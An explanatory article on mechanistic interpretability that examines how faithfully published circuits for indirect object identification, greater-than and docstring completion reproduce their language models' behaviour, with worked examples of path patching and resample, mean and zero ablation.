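# Do Circuits Found in Language Models Reproduce the Full Model? Faithfulness Tests on Indirect Object Identification, Greater-Than and Docstring Completion

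## What is a circuit, and when is it faithful?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers believe carries out one task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through the computations inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would help explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

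Three circuits in small language models have become standard test cases. One picks out the person who receives something in a sentence (indirect object identification, or IOI), one completes a span of years with a later year (greater-than), and one supplies the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function (docstring completion). Researchers claim that each circuit, though a small part of its model, accounts for most of the model's behaviour on the task. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output matches the full model's when experimenters replace everything outside the circuit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which the three circuits did worst, and found that the IOI and docstring circuits can produce output far from the full model's on quite ordinary inputs.

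### How a transformer predicts the next token

All three circuits are parts of transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Such a model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, the natural continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 prompts of this kind from 15 sentence templates and tested GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model gave the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's on 99.3 per cent of the prompts, and the recipient's name had an average probability of 49 per cent.

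The model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, before it produces probabilities. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio between the two probabilities. On the IOI prompts, the recipient's logit exceeded the giver's by 3.56 on average. Since *e* to the power 3.56 is about 35, a prompt with exactly that difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

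The logits come out of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers known as its embedding, and each layer modifies the vector at every position in the text. Two sorts of component do the modifying:

- An attention head moves information between positions. At the final "to" in the example, a head can draw on the vector at "Mary". It compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at that position and each earlier one, and the comparison yields a set of weights. It then adds up a third quantity, the value, from those positions in proportion to the weights.
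- An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, spread evenly over 12 layers. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe heads as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts. IOI looks like a routing problem because the answer is already in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues searched only the heads.

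Neither sort of component overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it to a running total at that position, the residual stream. If e is the embedding, aₖ the combined output of the heads in layer k, and mₖ the output of that layer's MLP, the stream after the last layer of GPT-2 small is

e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂.

The step from this total to the logits is linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logit for "Mary" can therefore be written as a sum of direct contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP. However, the model rescales the total before each component uses it (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on the total itself. Researchers usually approximate the scale as fixed for a given input, which makes the contributions separable.

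### From a sum to a graph

An attention head in the ninth layer takes as input the residual stream at that point, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP in the eight layers below. A diagram can show this as a single line running up through the model, with components attached to it. It can also show a separate arrow to the head from each earlier component, because the arrows add up to the same input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, present the two drawings side by side as equivalent descriptions of one computation.

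Circuit research uses the version with separate arrows as its graph. The nodes are the components, plus the embedding at the start and the output at the end. An edge is the signal one node sends to one later node. Every node has an edge to every later node, however many layers apart they are, because a node's output stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges to each other.

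Even a small model has a large graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a number that follows directly from the architecture. Each attention head takes separate query, key and value inputs, so it receives three edges from every earlier node, while an MLP or the final output receives one edge from each earlier node. That gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output (one from the embedding, 144 from the heads and 12 from the MLPs).

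Edges allow finer cuts than nodes because removing a node removes its influence on everything downstream, while removing an edge leaves the node's other signals alone. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), the researcher first chooses how detailed the nodes should be. They can be heads and MLPs or individual neurons, and each head can also count as a different node at each token position.

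### A circuit belongs to a task

A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the model's nodes and edges, together with the claim that these carry out a given task. The search for such subgraphs began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the vision network InceptionV1 and found groups of neurons that detect curves, with connections whose weights they could read as a small algorithm. Their nodes were features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations, and their edges were the weights between features. They made three deliberately speculative claims, one of which was that features connect to form circuits that can be studied rigorously.

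Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers, starting with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues then used it to study indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Their IOI circuit has 26 attention heads. On their account, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit's nodes are whole heads, a much coarser unit than Olah's features, and the evidence comes largely from experiments in which the researchers intervene on a head and measure the effect on the logits.

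Conmy and colleagues define a task as a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a noticeable pattern, along with a second set in which the pattern is absent. Hanna and colleagues add a metric, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". "The IOI circuit" therefore means a circuit in GPT-2 small for the sentences those 15 templates produce. Finding it does not establish how the model handles indirect objects in other text, such as a newspaper article. Barez and colleagues distinguish this kind of circuit, which covers a capability across a dataset, from a newer kind that traces the model's decision on a single query.

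The circuit found for a task can depend on the prompts used to find it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, for a separate circuit for each prompt on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. Prompts from different templates activated different circuits, even when the task was nominally the same. A circuit found by averaging over many templates may therefore be a blend of several circuits.

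### Why test for faithfulness?

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. It is complete if it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. It is minimal if it contains no nodes irrelevant to the task.

To test the first of these, experimenters run the circuit by itself. A transformer does not run normally with most of its parts missing, so they keep the whole network in place and overwrite the signals outside the circuit with substitutes, such as those from a prompt about other people. If the output barely changes, the circuit was enough to produce it. Miller and colleagues treat the result as a matter of degree, since any explanation of a network will leave something out.

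The whole model passes this test trivially, because when every edge belongs to the circuit, nothing is overwritten and the test is an ordinary run of the model. On the scale that Wu and colleagues use, it scores exactly 1. It is also complete, but useless as an explanation. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the size of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges, roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

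Faithfulness tests matter because researchers study a circuit in place of a full model that is too big to study directly. If the circuit behaves differently from the model, conclusions about the circuit may not apply to the model, even if the explanation of the circuit's parts sounds sensible. Similarity to a published circuit is also only weak evidence of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared two automatic search methods that both found circuits sharing most of their nodes with reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's on many tasks.

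### Same average, same output, same computation

A high faithfulness score can be evidence for three claims of very different strength, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim of faithfulness is that the circuit does as well as the model on average. Wang and colleagues measured this for IOI and found that the circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 per cent. But matching averages can hide large differences on individual prompts. If the model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 7 on one and 0 on the other, their averages are identical, yet the circuit gives Mary and John equal logits on the second prompt. Miller and colleagues found wide variation of this kind in the IOI circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

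A more demanding claim is that the circuit gives the same output as the model on each input. This claim can cover the probabilities of all possible next tokens as well as those of the two names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that understanding a model requires this. A component that matters only on a rare type of sentence hardly affects the average, so a circuit can omit it and still score well on average. Wu and colleagues are less worried about bad scores on single prompts. Their score divides the circuit's behaviour by the model's, and they find extreme values mostly where the model's own behaviour is weak, which makes a modest discrepancy look large. This is a fair objection to ratio scores, but it applies less to KL divergence, the measure uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso chose. KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities without dividing by the strength of the behaviour.

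The strongest claim is that the circuit computes its answer the way the model does. Matching outputs cannot prove this, because different procedures can agree on every prompt in a set. If the recipient always came first, as Mary does in the example, the rule "repeat the first name" would give the same answers as "find the name that occurs only once". The IOI prompts use both orders, which rules out this shortcut, but no finite set of prompts can rule out every shortcut.

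Redundancy can make a faithful circuit incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone would be faithful but would leave out half of the mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues found something related in real models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, and circuits with different edges implemented the same computation. They warn against taking any single discovered circuit as the unique mechanism.

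A circuit that matches the full model's output on every input also matches it on average, but neither kind of match guarantees that the two share a mechanism. A low faithfulness score is also unreliable evidence that the mechanisms differ. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that experimenters measure faithfulness after replacing the signals outside the circuit, while the question is about the intact network. A circuit that is the model's actual mechanism could score poorly because the substituted signals disturb it, and another circuit of the same size could score higher.

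## What do the three circuits claim, and how were they first tested?

The three research teams each claimed that their circuit explained how the model does the task, as well as matching the model's outputs. Each team described an algorithm, gave every group of components a role in it, and then tested whether those components were enough to do the task. The tests replaced different parts of the model and used different scores, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

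An attention head's number gives its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero. Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, for example, is the seventh head in the tenth layer. An MLP's number gives only its layer, also counted from zero, so MLP 8 is in the ninth layer.

### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by discarding the repeated name, "John". They sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes, each with its own part in this procedure.

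The IOI researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the signal one head sends along one route with the signal it produces on a similar sentence about three different people. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered. They started with heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for heads that affect those heads, and continued down to the lowest layers.

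| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repeat by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
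| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to copy the name if the name movers stop working |

In the example, information about John reaches the second "John" by two routes. The duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads attend to the next word, "went", where the previous token heads have recorded that the previous word was "John". Both groups leave a signal at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads at the final "to" use that signal to change the name movers' queries, so that the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name.

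Several experiments support these roles. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

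They also separated two kinds of information in the output of the S-inhibition heads: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. They replaced the output of these heads with output from altered sentences, so that each kind of information could be correct or misleading. A simple formula described the resulting logit difference well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. "Name" is 1 if the name is correct, 0 if it is a random name, and −1 if the two names are swapped. The formula gives 3.30 when both are correct, and the measured value was 3.55. It gives −3.30 when both are reversed, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary. The S-inhibition heads therefore work mainly through information about position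 in the sentence, and less through information about which name to avoid.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They disabled all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They then selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout, leaving out heads that already belonged to another class and using a threshold of 2 per cent that they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. The other four are mixed, and at least one favours the giver's name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. Unlike the heads in the other classes, these were chosen for what they do when the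 name movers are disabled, and they do much less in the intact model.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names (mean ablation). They averaged separately for each sentence template, so the replacement preserved the grammar and removed only the names. They treated each head at each token position as a separate node, and kept the S-inhibition heads, for example, only at the final token. The circuit contains 1.1 per cent of these nodes.

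Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, so the circuit that recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference consisted of 26 heads plus all twelve MLPs. Disabling any one MLP except the first had little effect, but disabling those eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The researchers left the MLPs' role to future work.

The faithfulness score was also a weak guide to which heads belong in the circuit. A reduced version with 13 heads, and no backup or negative name movers, scored about as well. To tell the two apart, Wang and colleagues tested completeness. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the model M, and measured the gap

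|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

where F is the average logit difference. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should suffer equally. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class, and the 13-head version did not. However, a step-by-step search for the worst possible K found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The sets responsible mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. The circuit did better on minimality, since every head in it changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference in some setting.

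They also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the giver's name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of the giver did not have this effect. This supports the claim about duplicate detection, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", but Wang and colleagues' analysis does not cover this. They also could not explain why these heads attend where they do in ordinary IOI sentences, or how the induction heads produce information about position.

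### Greater-than

The IOI circuit moves a name from one place to another, whereas the greater-than task requires the model to produce something that is not in the prompt. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) also studied GPT-2 small, giving it prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so the natural continuation is a two-digit number above 32. They built their prompts from 120 nouns that can have a duration and years from the twelfth to eighteenth centuries, leaving out years such as 1700 that the model reads as a single token.

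There are many correct answers, so they could not use a logit difference between two tokens. For a start year YY, they added up the probabilities of all later two-digit years and subtracted the probabilities of the rest:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent. A model could score well by always answering "99", so a second measure, cutoff sharpness, tests whether the output follows the start year. It is the probability of the year just after YY minus the probability of the year just before YY, and GPT-2 small averaged 6.0 per cent.

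Their circuit has seven attention heads and four MLPs, which work in two stages. The heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend from the final token to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years. To see what each component adds, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits, a technique called the logit lens. The heads strongly raised the logit of the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the logits of later years, and MLP 11 raised those of roughly the next fifty years, which keeps the predicted war to a plausible length.

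MLP 8 showed no such pattern, because it works mainly through the MLPs above it. Hanna and colleagues found that corrupting its direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14 per cent, while corrupting its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39 per cent. They also examined the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. No single neuron computes greater-than, because a neuron's activation can only scale one fixed pattern of preferences over years. But the ten most important neurons together gave a rough version of the right pattern, and larger groups gave a sharper one.

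Hanna and colleagues made a corrupted copy of each prompt in which the start year ends in "01", so that 1732 becomes 1701. They then ran the model with only the circuit's edges carrying the real start year and everything else carrying signals from the 01 prompt (resample ablation). This is a demanding test, because a component that received "01" will push the model towards almost any year, including years before 1732. The circuit still reached a probability difference of 72.7 per cent, which they put at 89.5 per cent of the full model's. When they gave the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the real one, the score fell to −36.6 per cent.

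The circuit scored 8 per cent on cutoff sharpness, higher than the full model. Its cutoff at the start year was therefore sharper than the model's, but it separated valid from invalid years less well overall, a difference that either score alone would have hidden.

That first circuit starts at the heads and does not explain where their inputs come from. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced it back to the input tokens, adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. The extended circuit reached 71.5 per cent, and its cutoff sharpness rose further, to 10.5 per cent. However, they left the heads' queries uncorrupted, so the test does not cover everything that determines where the heads attend.

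They then tried the year-span circuit on other prompts:

- It recovered 98.8 per cent of performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17".
- It recovered 88.9 per cent on price ranges, such as "from $17YY to $17".
- It recovered only 67.8 per cent on rising lists of years. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads brought this to 90.3 per cent.

The circuit also runs on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. When a sentence says what year something ended and asks when it started, GPT-2 small should predict an earlier year, but the same circuit makes it predict a later one, with a recovery above 90 per cent. Years BC cause the same error. The circuit accounts for wrong answers as well as right ones, which is good evidence that it describes the model and not just the task. However, on "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would give a right answer, the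 model uses other components and repeats YY. The circuit is therefore narrower than a general sense of numerical order.

Hanna and colleagues could not settle whether the MLPs compute the comparison or look up memorised answers. The model's internal vectors line up in order of year, which might have explained the computation, but removing the dimensions that showed this order barely changed performance. When they erased all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. They concluded that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability, and noted that their model was small and their dataset narrow.

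### Docstring completion

The docstring circuit was found in a smaller model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained on ordinary text and Python code. A docstring is the note inside a Python function that explains what it does, often with one line for each argument. If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and its docstring already describes load and size, the model should predict "files" after the next "param" marker. The model was right on about 75 per cent of prompts like this.

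Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, identified at least three ways a model could get the answer. It could find the argument that follows "size" in the definition, count docstring lines and pick the third argument, or rule out the names already used. They were fairly certain that the model uses at least the first two methods, but chose to study only the first. To isolate it, they added extra arguments to the definition so that the other two methods would give the wrong answer. On this harder task, the model's accuracy fell to 56 per cent, and the correct name scored an average of only 0.5 logits above the best wrong one.

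They describe the matching method as follows:

1. In the function definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it. Head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". The position of "files" now carries a record that "size" came before.
2. In the docstring, heads 0.2 and 1.4 bring information about "size" from its own line to the last "param".
3. At the last "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 look for the argument whose record matches, find "files", and copy it to the output.

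The longest chain has three levels of composition, where each level is a head using the output of an earlier one. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 depend on head 2.0, which depends on head 1.4, which depends on heads in layer 0.

Head 1.4 appears in two of these steps, with a different job in each. At a comma in the definition, it attends to the last few tokens. At "param" in the docstring, it works as an induction head, finding the previous "param" and attending to the word that follows. To find out what determines its behaviour, Heimersheim and Janiak gave the model short sequences of three random words with the same special token at each end. When the special token was "param", the head at the final token attended to the first of the three words, as an induction head would. When it was a comma, the head attended to itself and its nearest neighbours. With most ordinary words, it attended only to the marker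 that begins the text, which they took to mean that it was inactive. Earlier tokens also matter, because a comma that followed an equals sign produced the induction pattern. They suspect that this helps with arguments that have default values, such as "size=None".

Experimenters who keep or replace head 1.4 as a whole cannot tell which of its two jobs the circuit needs. To find out, they would have to treat the head as a separate node at each position or cut its edges one at a time.

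Head 1.4 attends more to "size" than to "load", although both follow a "param", because it receives a position signal from head 0.4. A head can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, and head 0.4 spreads its attention so that the share on the start of the text shrinks as more tokens come before the current one. That share works as a rough measure of position. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two words, head 1.4 attended more to "load". Swapping the positional information that the model adds to each token's embedding, the more obvious source of the signal, barely changed head 1.4's attention.

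The circuit also has two supporting heads. Head 0.5 mostly re-encodes the current token, and head 1.2 makes the last two heads less likely to copy a name from the docstring instead of the definition. These two, head 0.4 and the five heads in the numbered steps make up the circuit's eight heads.

In their final check, Heimersheim and Janiak used resample ablation on every head outside the circuit. The circuit chose the right argument 42 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the full model and 17 per cent for chance. Adding head 1.0 raised this to 48 per cent, and adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 as well raised it to 58 per cent. They warned that the circuit recovers only up to half of the model's performance. Measured from chance, 42 per cent is about 64 per cent of the way to the full model's accuracy. It is only about 45 per cent of the way to 72 per cent, the accuracy the model reached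 when they removed heads 0.0 and 2.2, which interfere with the task.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a circuit matches its model. The eleven-head version is slightly more accurate than the full model, and a circuit that left out the two harmful heads could beat the model by a wide margin without behaving like it. Heimersheim and Janiak tested whole heads but not the particular connections or positions in their account, and they were less sure of head 0.2 than of the others. Their corrupted prompts changed the argument names but kept "param" and the layout, so the experiments barely detected heads that respond only to those features.

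### From heads to lists of edges

Only the greater-than test cut individual edges. Researchers needed complete edge lists later, to grade methods for automatic circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues therefore rewrote all three circuits as lists of edges, with 1,041 for IOI, 262 for greater-than and 37 for docstring completion. Each list required decisions that the original work had left open.

For IOI, they started from Wang and colleagues' diagram, which has arrows between classes of heads. Wherever an arrow joined two classes, they connected every head in one class to every head in the other, through the query or through the key and value as the diagram indicated. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. The second decision had much the larger effect. By the all-pairs rule, the arrows between classes come to just 124 edges:

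| Connection | Calculation | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token to induction | 2 × 4 × 2 (key and value) | 16 |
| Duplicate token to S-inhibition | 3 × 4 × 2 (key and value) | 24 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | 4 × 4 × 2 (key and value) | 32 |
| S-inhibition to all three kinds of name mover | 4 × 13 (query) | 52 |

The IOI circuit has 690 edges between heads and MLPs. A head in layer k receives three edges from each of the k MLPs below it, one each to its query, key and value, and sends one edge to each of the 12 − k MLPs after it. Across the circuit's 26 heads, this gives 567 incoming edges and 123 outgoing edges. About two-thirds of the circuit's edges therefore connect heads to MLPs, whose role Wang and colleagues did not determine.

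The other two lists involved different compromises. In the greater-than circuit, many earlier components feed the queries of the middle heads. Including them all would have more than doubled the list, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the early MLPs. In the docstring circuit, they left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which Heimersheim and Janiak considered essential even though their own experiments could hardly detect them. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so a search method that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

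Edge counts can also differ for the same circuit. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, while *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses 32,491, the count that follows from the architecture. The difference of 432 is exactly three for each of the 144 heads, most likely because the larger count includes three links inside each head, one each for its query, key and value. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit would have 78 such links, and removing them would reduce the circuit's 1,041 edges to 963. A study that reports 963 edges may therefore be testing the same circuit as Conmy and colleagues. A count of 739 would require some further difference in which edges to include. For example, the count would fall by 129 if MLPs fed the keys and values but not the queries of the thirteen name movers of all kinds.

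Circuit definitions also differ in how they treat token positions. Conmy and colleagues' list does not separate positions, so an edge in the circuit stays intact at every token. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses a stricter version of the IOI circuit, in which the duplicate token heads receive input only from the second mention of the giver's name. To handle sentences that also repeat the recipient's name, its circuit needed ten more edges, all from the second mention of that name. The positions in the docstring circuit are partly guesswork because the original post left some unspecified, according to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the circuit-testing library AutoCircuit. The library's code therefore includes every position from the first relevant argument in the definition to the end of the prompt.

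Published accounts don't always agree on which heads belong to a circuit. For indirect object identification, the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues mentions 28 heads, while the full paper has 26. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists both an eight-head and an eleven-head docstring circuit, which score 0.54 and 0.66 respectively under mean ablation.

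The older versions of the circuits, made of heads, also remain in use. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the IOI circuit as 26 heads and the docstring circuit as eight. The choice between heads and edges affects which signals a test preserves. The 26 IOI heads form 295 pairs in different layers, and each pair can connect through the later head's queries, keys or values, which makes 885 possible edges. A test that keeps whole heads keeps all of these edges, except where its choice of positions blocks them. A test based on the edge list keeps 124 and replaces the signals on the other 761, so the same 26 heads can score differently in the two tests.

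## How does resample ablation run a circuit on its own?

A list of edges specifies which signals belong to a circuit. To run the circuit on its own, experimenters have to replace all the other signals. In resample ablation, the replacements come from a second run of the same model on a different prompt.

The clean input, x, is the prompt under study, and the corrupted input, x′, is the prompt that provides the substitute activations. In an IOI test, x might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and x′ might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which has no repeated name and so no right answer.

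### The procedure

Conmy and colleagues and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso both test circuits edge by edge, as follows:

1. Run the full model on x′ and store the output of every component at every token.
2. Start a run on x, working upwards from the lowest layer.
3. At each component, begin with the usual sum of incoming signals. For every incoming edge outside the circuit, subtract what the sender has just produced and add what it produced on x′.
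4. Let the component compute its output from this mixed sum, and carry on to the next layer.
5. At the top, read off the probabilities for the next token. This result is C(x, x′).

A component Y therefore receives

input to Y = (sum of X's current output over kept edges X→Y) + (sum of X(x′) over replaced edges X→Y).

A sender's output can differ from its output in an ordinary run on x because replacements earlier in the model may have changed it. To score the circuit, experimenters also run the unaltered model on x and compare its output, M(x), with the circuit's output, C(x, x′).

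A toy model in which every signal is a single number shows the arithmetic. The embedding is 1 on the clean input and 2 on the corrupted one. A sender S triples the embedding. Two readers in the layer above, P and Q, each receive the embedding plus S's output. P doubles its input, and Q squares its input. The model's output is the sum of the embedding, S, P and Q. The circuit contains every edge except the one from S to Q.

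| | Full model on x | Full model on x′ | Circuit, C(x, x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output of S | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Input to P | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Input to Q | 4 | 8 | 4 − 3 + 6 = 7 |
| Output of P | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Output of Q | 16 | 64 | 49 |
| Model output | 28 | 88 | 61 |

In the circuit run, S sends its clean signal, 3, to P and its corrupted signal, 6, to Q. Q then recomputes its value as 49, which it does not take on either prompt. If the experimenters had replaced the whole node S, then P, Q and the output would all have received 6, and the model's output would have been 70.

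In a real transformer, one head can send both clean and corrupted signals to the same later head. Conmy and colleagues' edge list for IOI connects the S-inhibition heads to the name movers only through the query, so S-inhibition head 8.6 sends a clean signal to the query of name mover 9.9 and corrupted signals to its key and value.

The procedure returns M(x) if the circuit contains every edge and M(x′) if it contains none, because every signal reaching the output then comes from the corrupted run. A circuit that misses the mechanism entirely will therefore tend to answer the corrupted prompt, which can be worse than guessing. Miller and colleagues saw this in a task where a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all of the model's signals with averages gave an accuracy near the 33 per cent expected from chance. Resampling them instead reduced accuracy to zero, because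 every corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport.

When resampling uses a single corrupted input, a component that receives only corrupted signals reproduces its stored output, so including its outgoing edges in the circuit makes no difference. Conmy and colleagues could therefore delete every edge that did not lie on a path from the input without changing the result. This does not hold when ablating with zeros or averages, since a component that receives only zeros can still produce a nonzero output.

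Some experimenters instead run the model on x′ and insert clean outputs at the circuit's components. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a looser test. The inserted outputs travel along all of a component's outgoing edges, including those outside the circuit, whereas the procedure above confines information about x to the circuit's edges.

### What resampling removes and what it leaves

Resampling removes only what differs between x and x′, because replacing a component's signal with an identical one changes nothing. In the IOI example, it removes the identity of the names and the fact that one of them occurs twice. It leaves the grammar, the store, the drink and everything else that makes a name a likely next word. A circuit can therefore do well on this test without containing any of the components that detect the need for a name.

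Miller and colleagues show how much the ablation method matters using a model built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the model's true mechanism is known. At each position in a list, the model outputs the proportion of entries so far that are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each entry. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling doesn't change the information on that edge, and a circuit that leaves the edge out works perfectly. Setting the same edge to zero breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, and they had to randomise the position signals in their corrupted runs to detect such components.

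Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who counts working out positions as part of the task needs a test that destroys positional information. The docstring tests similarly could not detect heads that respond only to the layout.

### Other replacement signals

Resampling is one of several ways to fill the gap, and they differ in what they remove and in how unusual the replacement is.

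| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | Would the component normally produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything | Nothing | Often not |
| Average over a set of prompts | Differences between prompts | What the prompts have in common | Not necessarily |
| Signal with random noise added | Some detail, depending on the strength of the noise | Whatever the noise does not drown out | Usually not |
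| Signal from a corrupted input | Differences between x and x′ | What x and x′ have in common | Yes, but on another prompt |
| Fitted constant (optimal ablation) | All information about the particular prompt | A fixed signal chosen to do the least harm | Not necessarily |

The choice of replacement value can change the result even when the circuit stays the same. In the toy model, replacing S's signal to Q with 0 gives an output of 13. Replacing it with 4.5, the average over the two prompts, gives 42.25, and replacing it with the corrupted signal gives 61. The full model's output is 28 in each case.

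*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over reference prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Removing the average is drastic because later layers learned to work with it present. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, setting 71 to 95 per cent of the edges to zero reduced accuracy to below 0.4 per cent in models with at least 410 million parameters.

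An average is usually less extreme, but the component may never produce it. In the toy model, S outputs only 3 or 6, so it never produces the average, 4.5. Averaging also removes all variation, so a later component that depends on a clearly high or low input receives a value in between.

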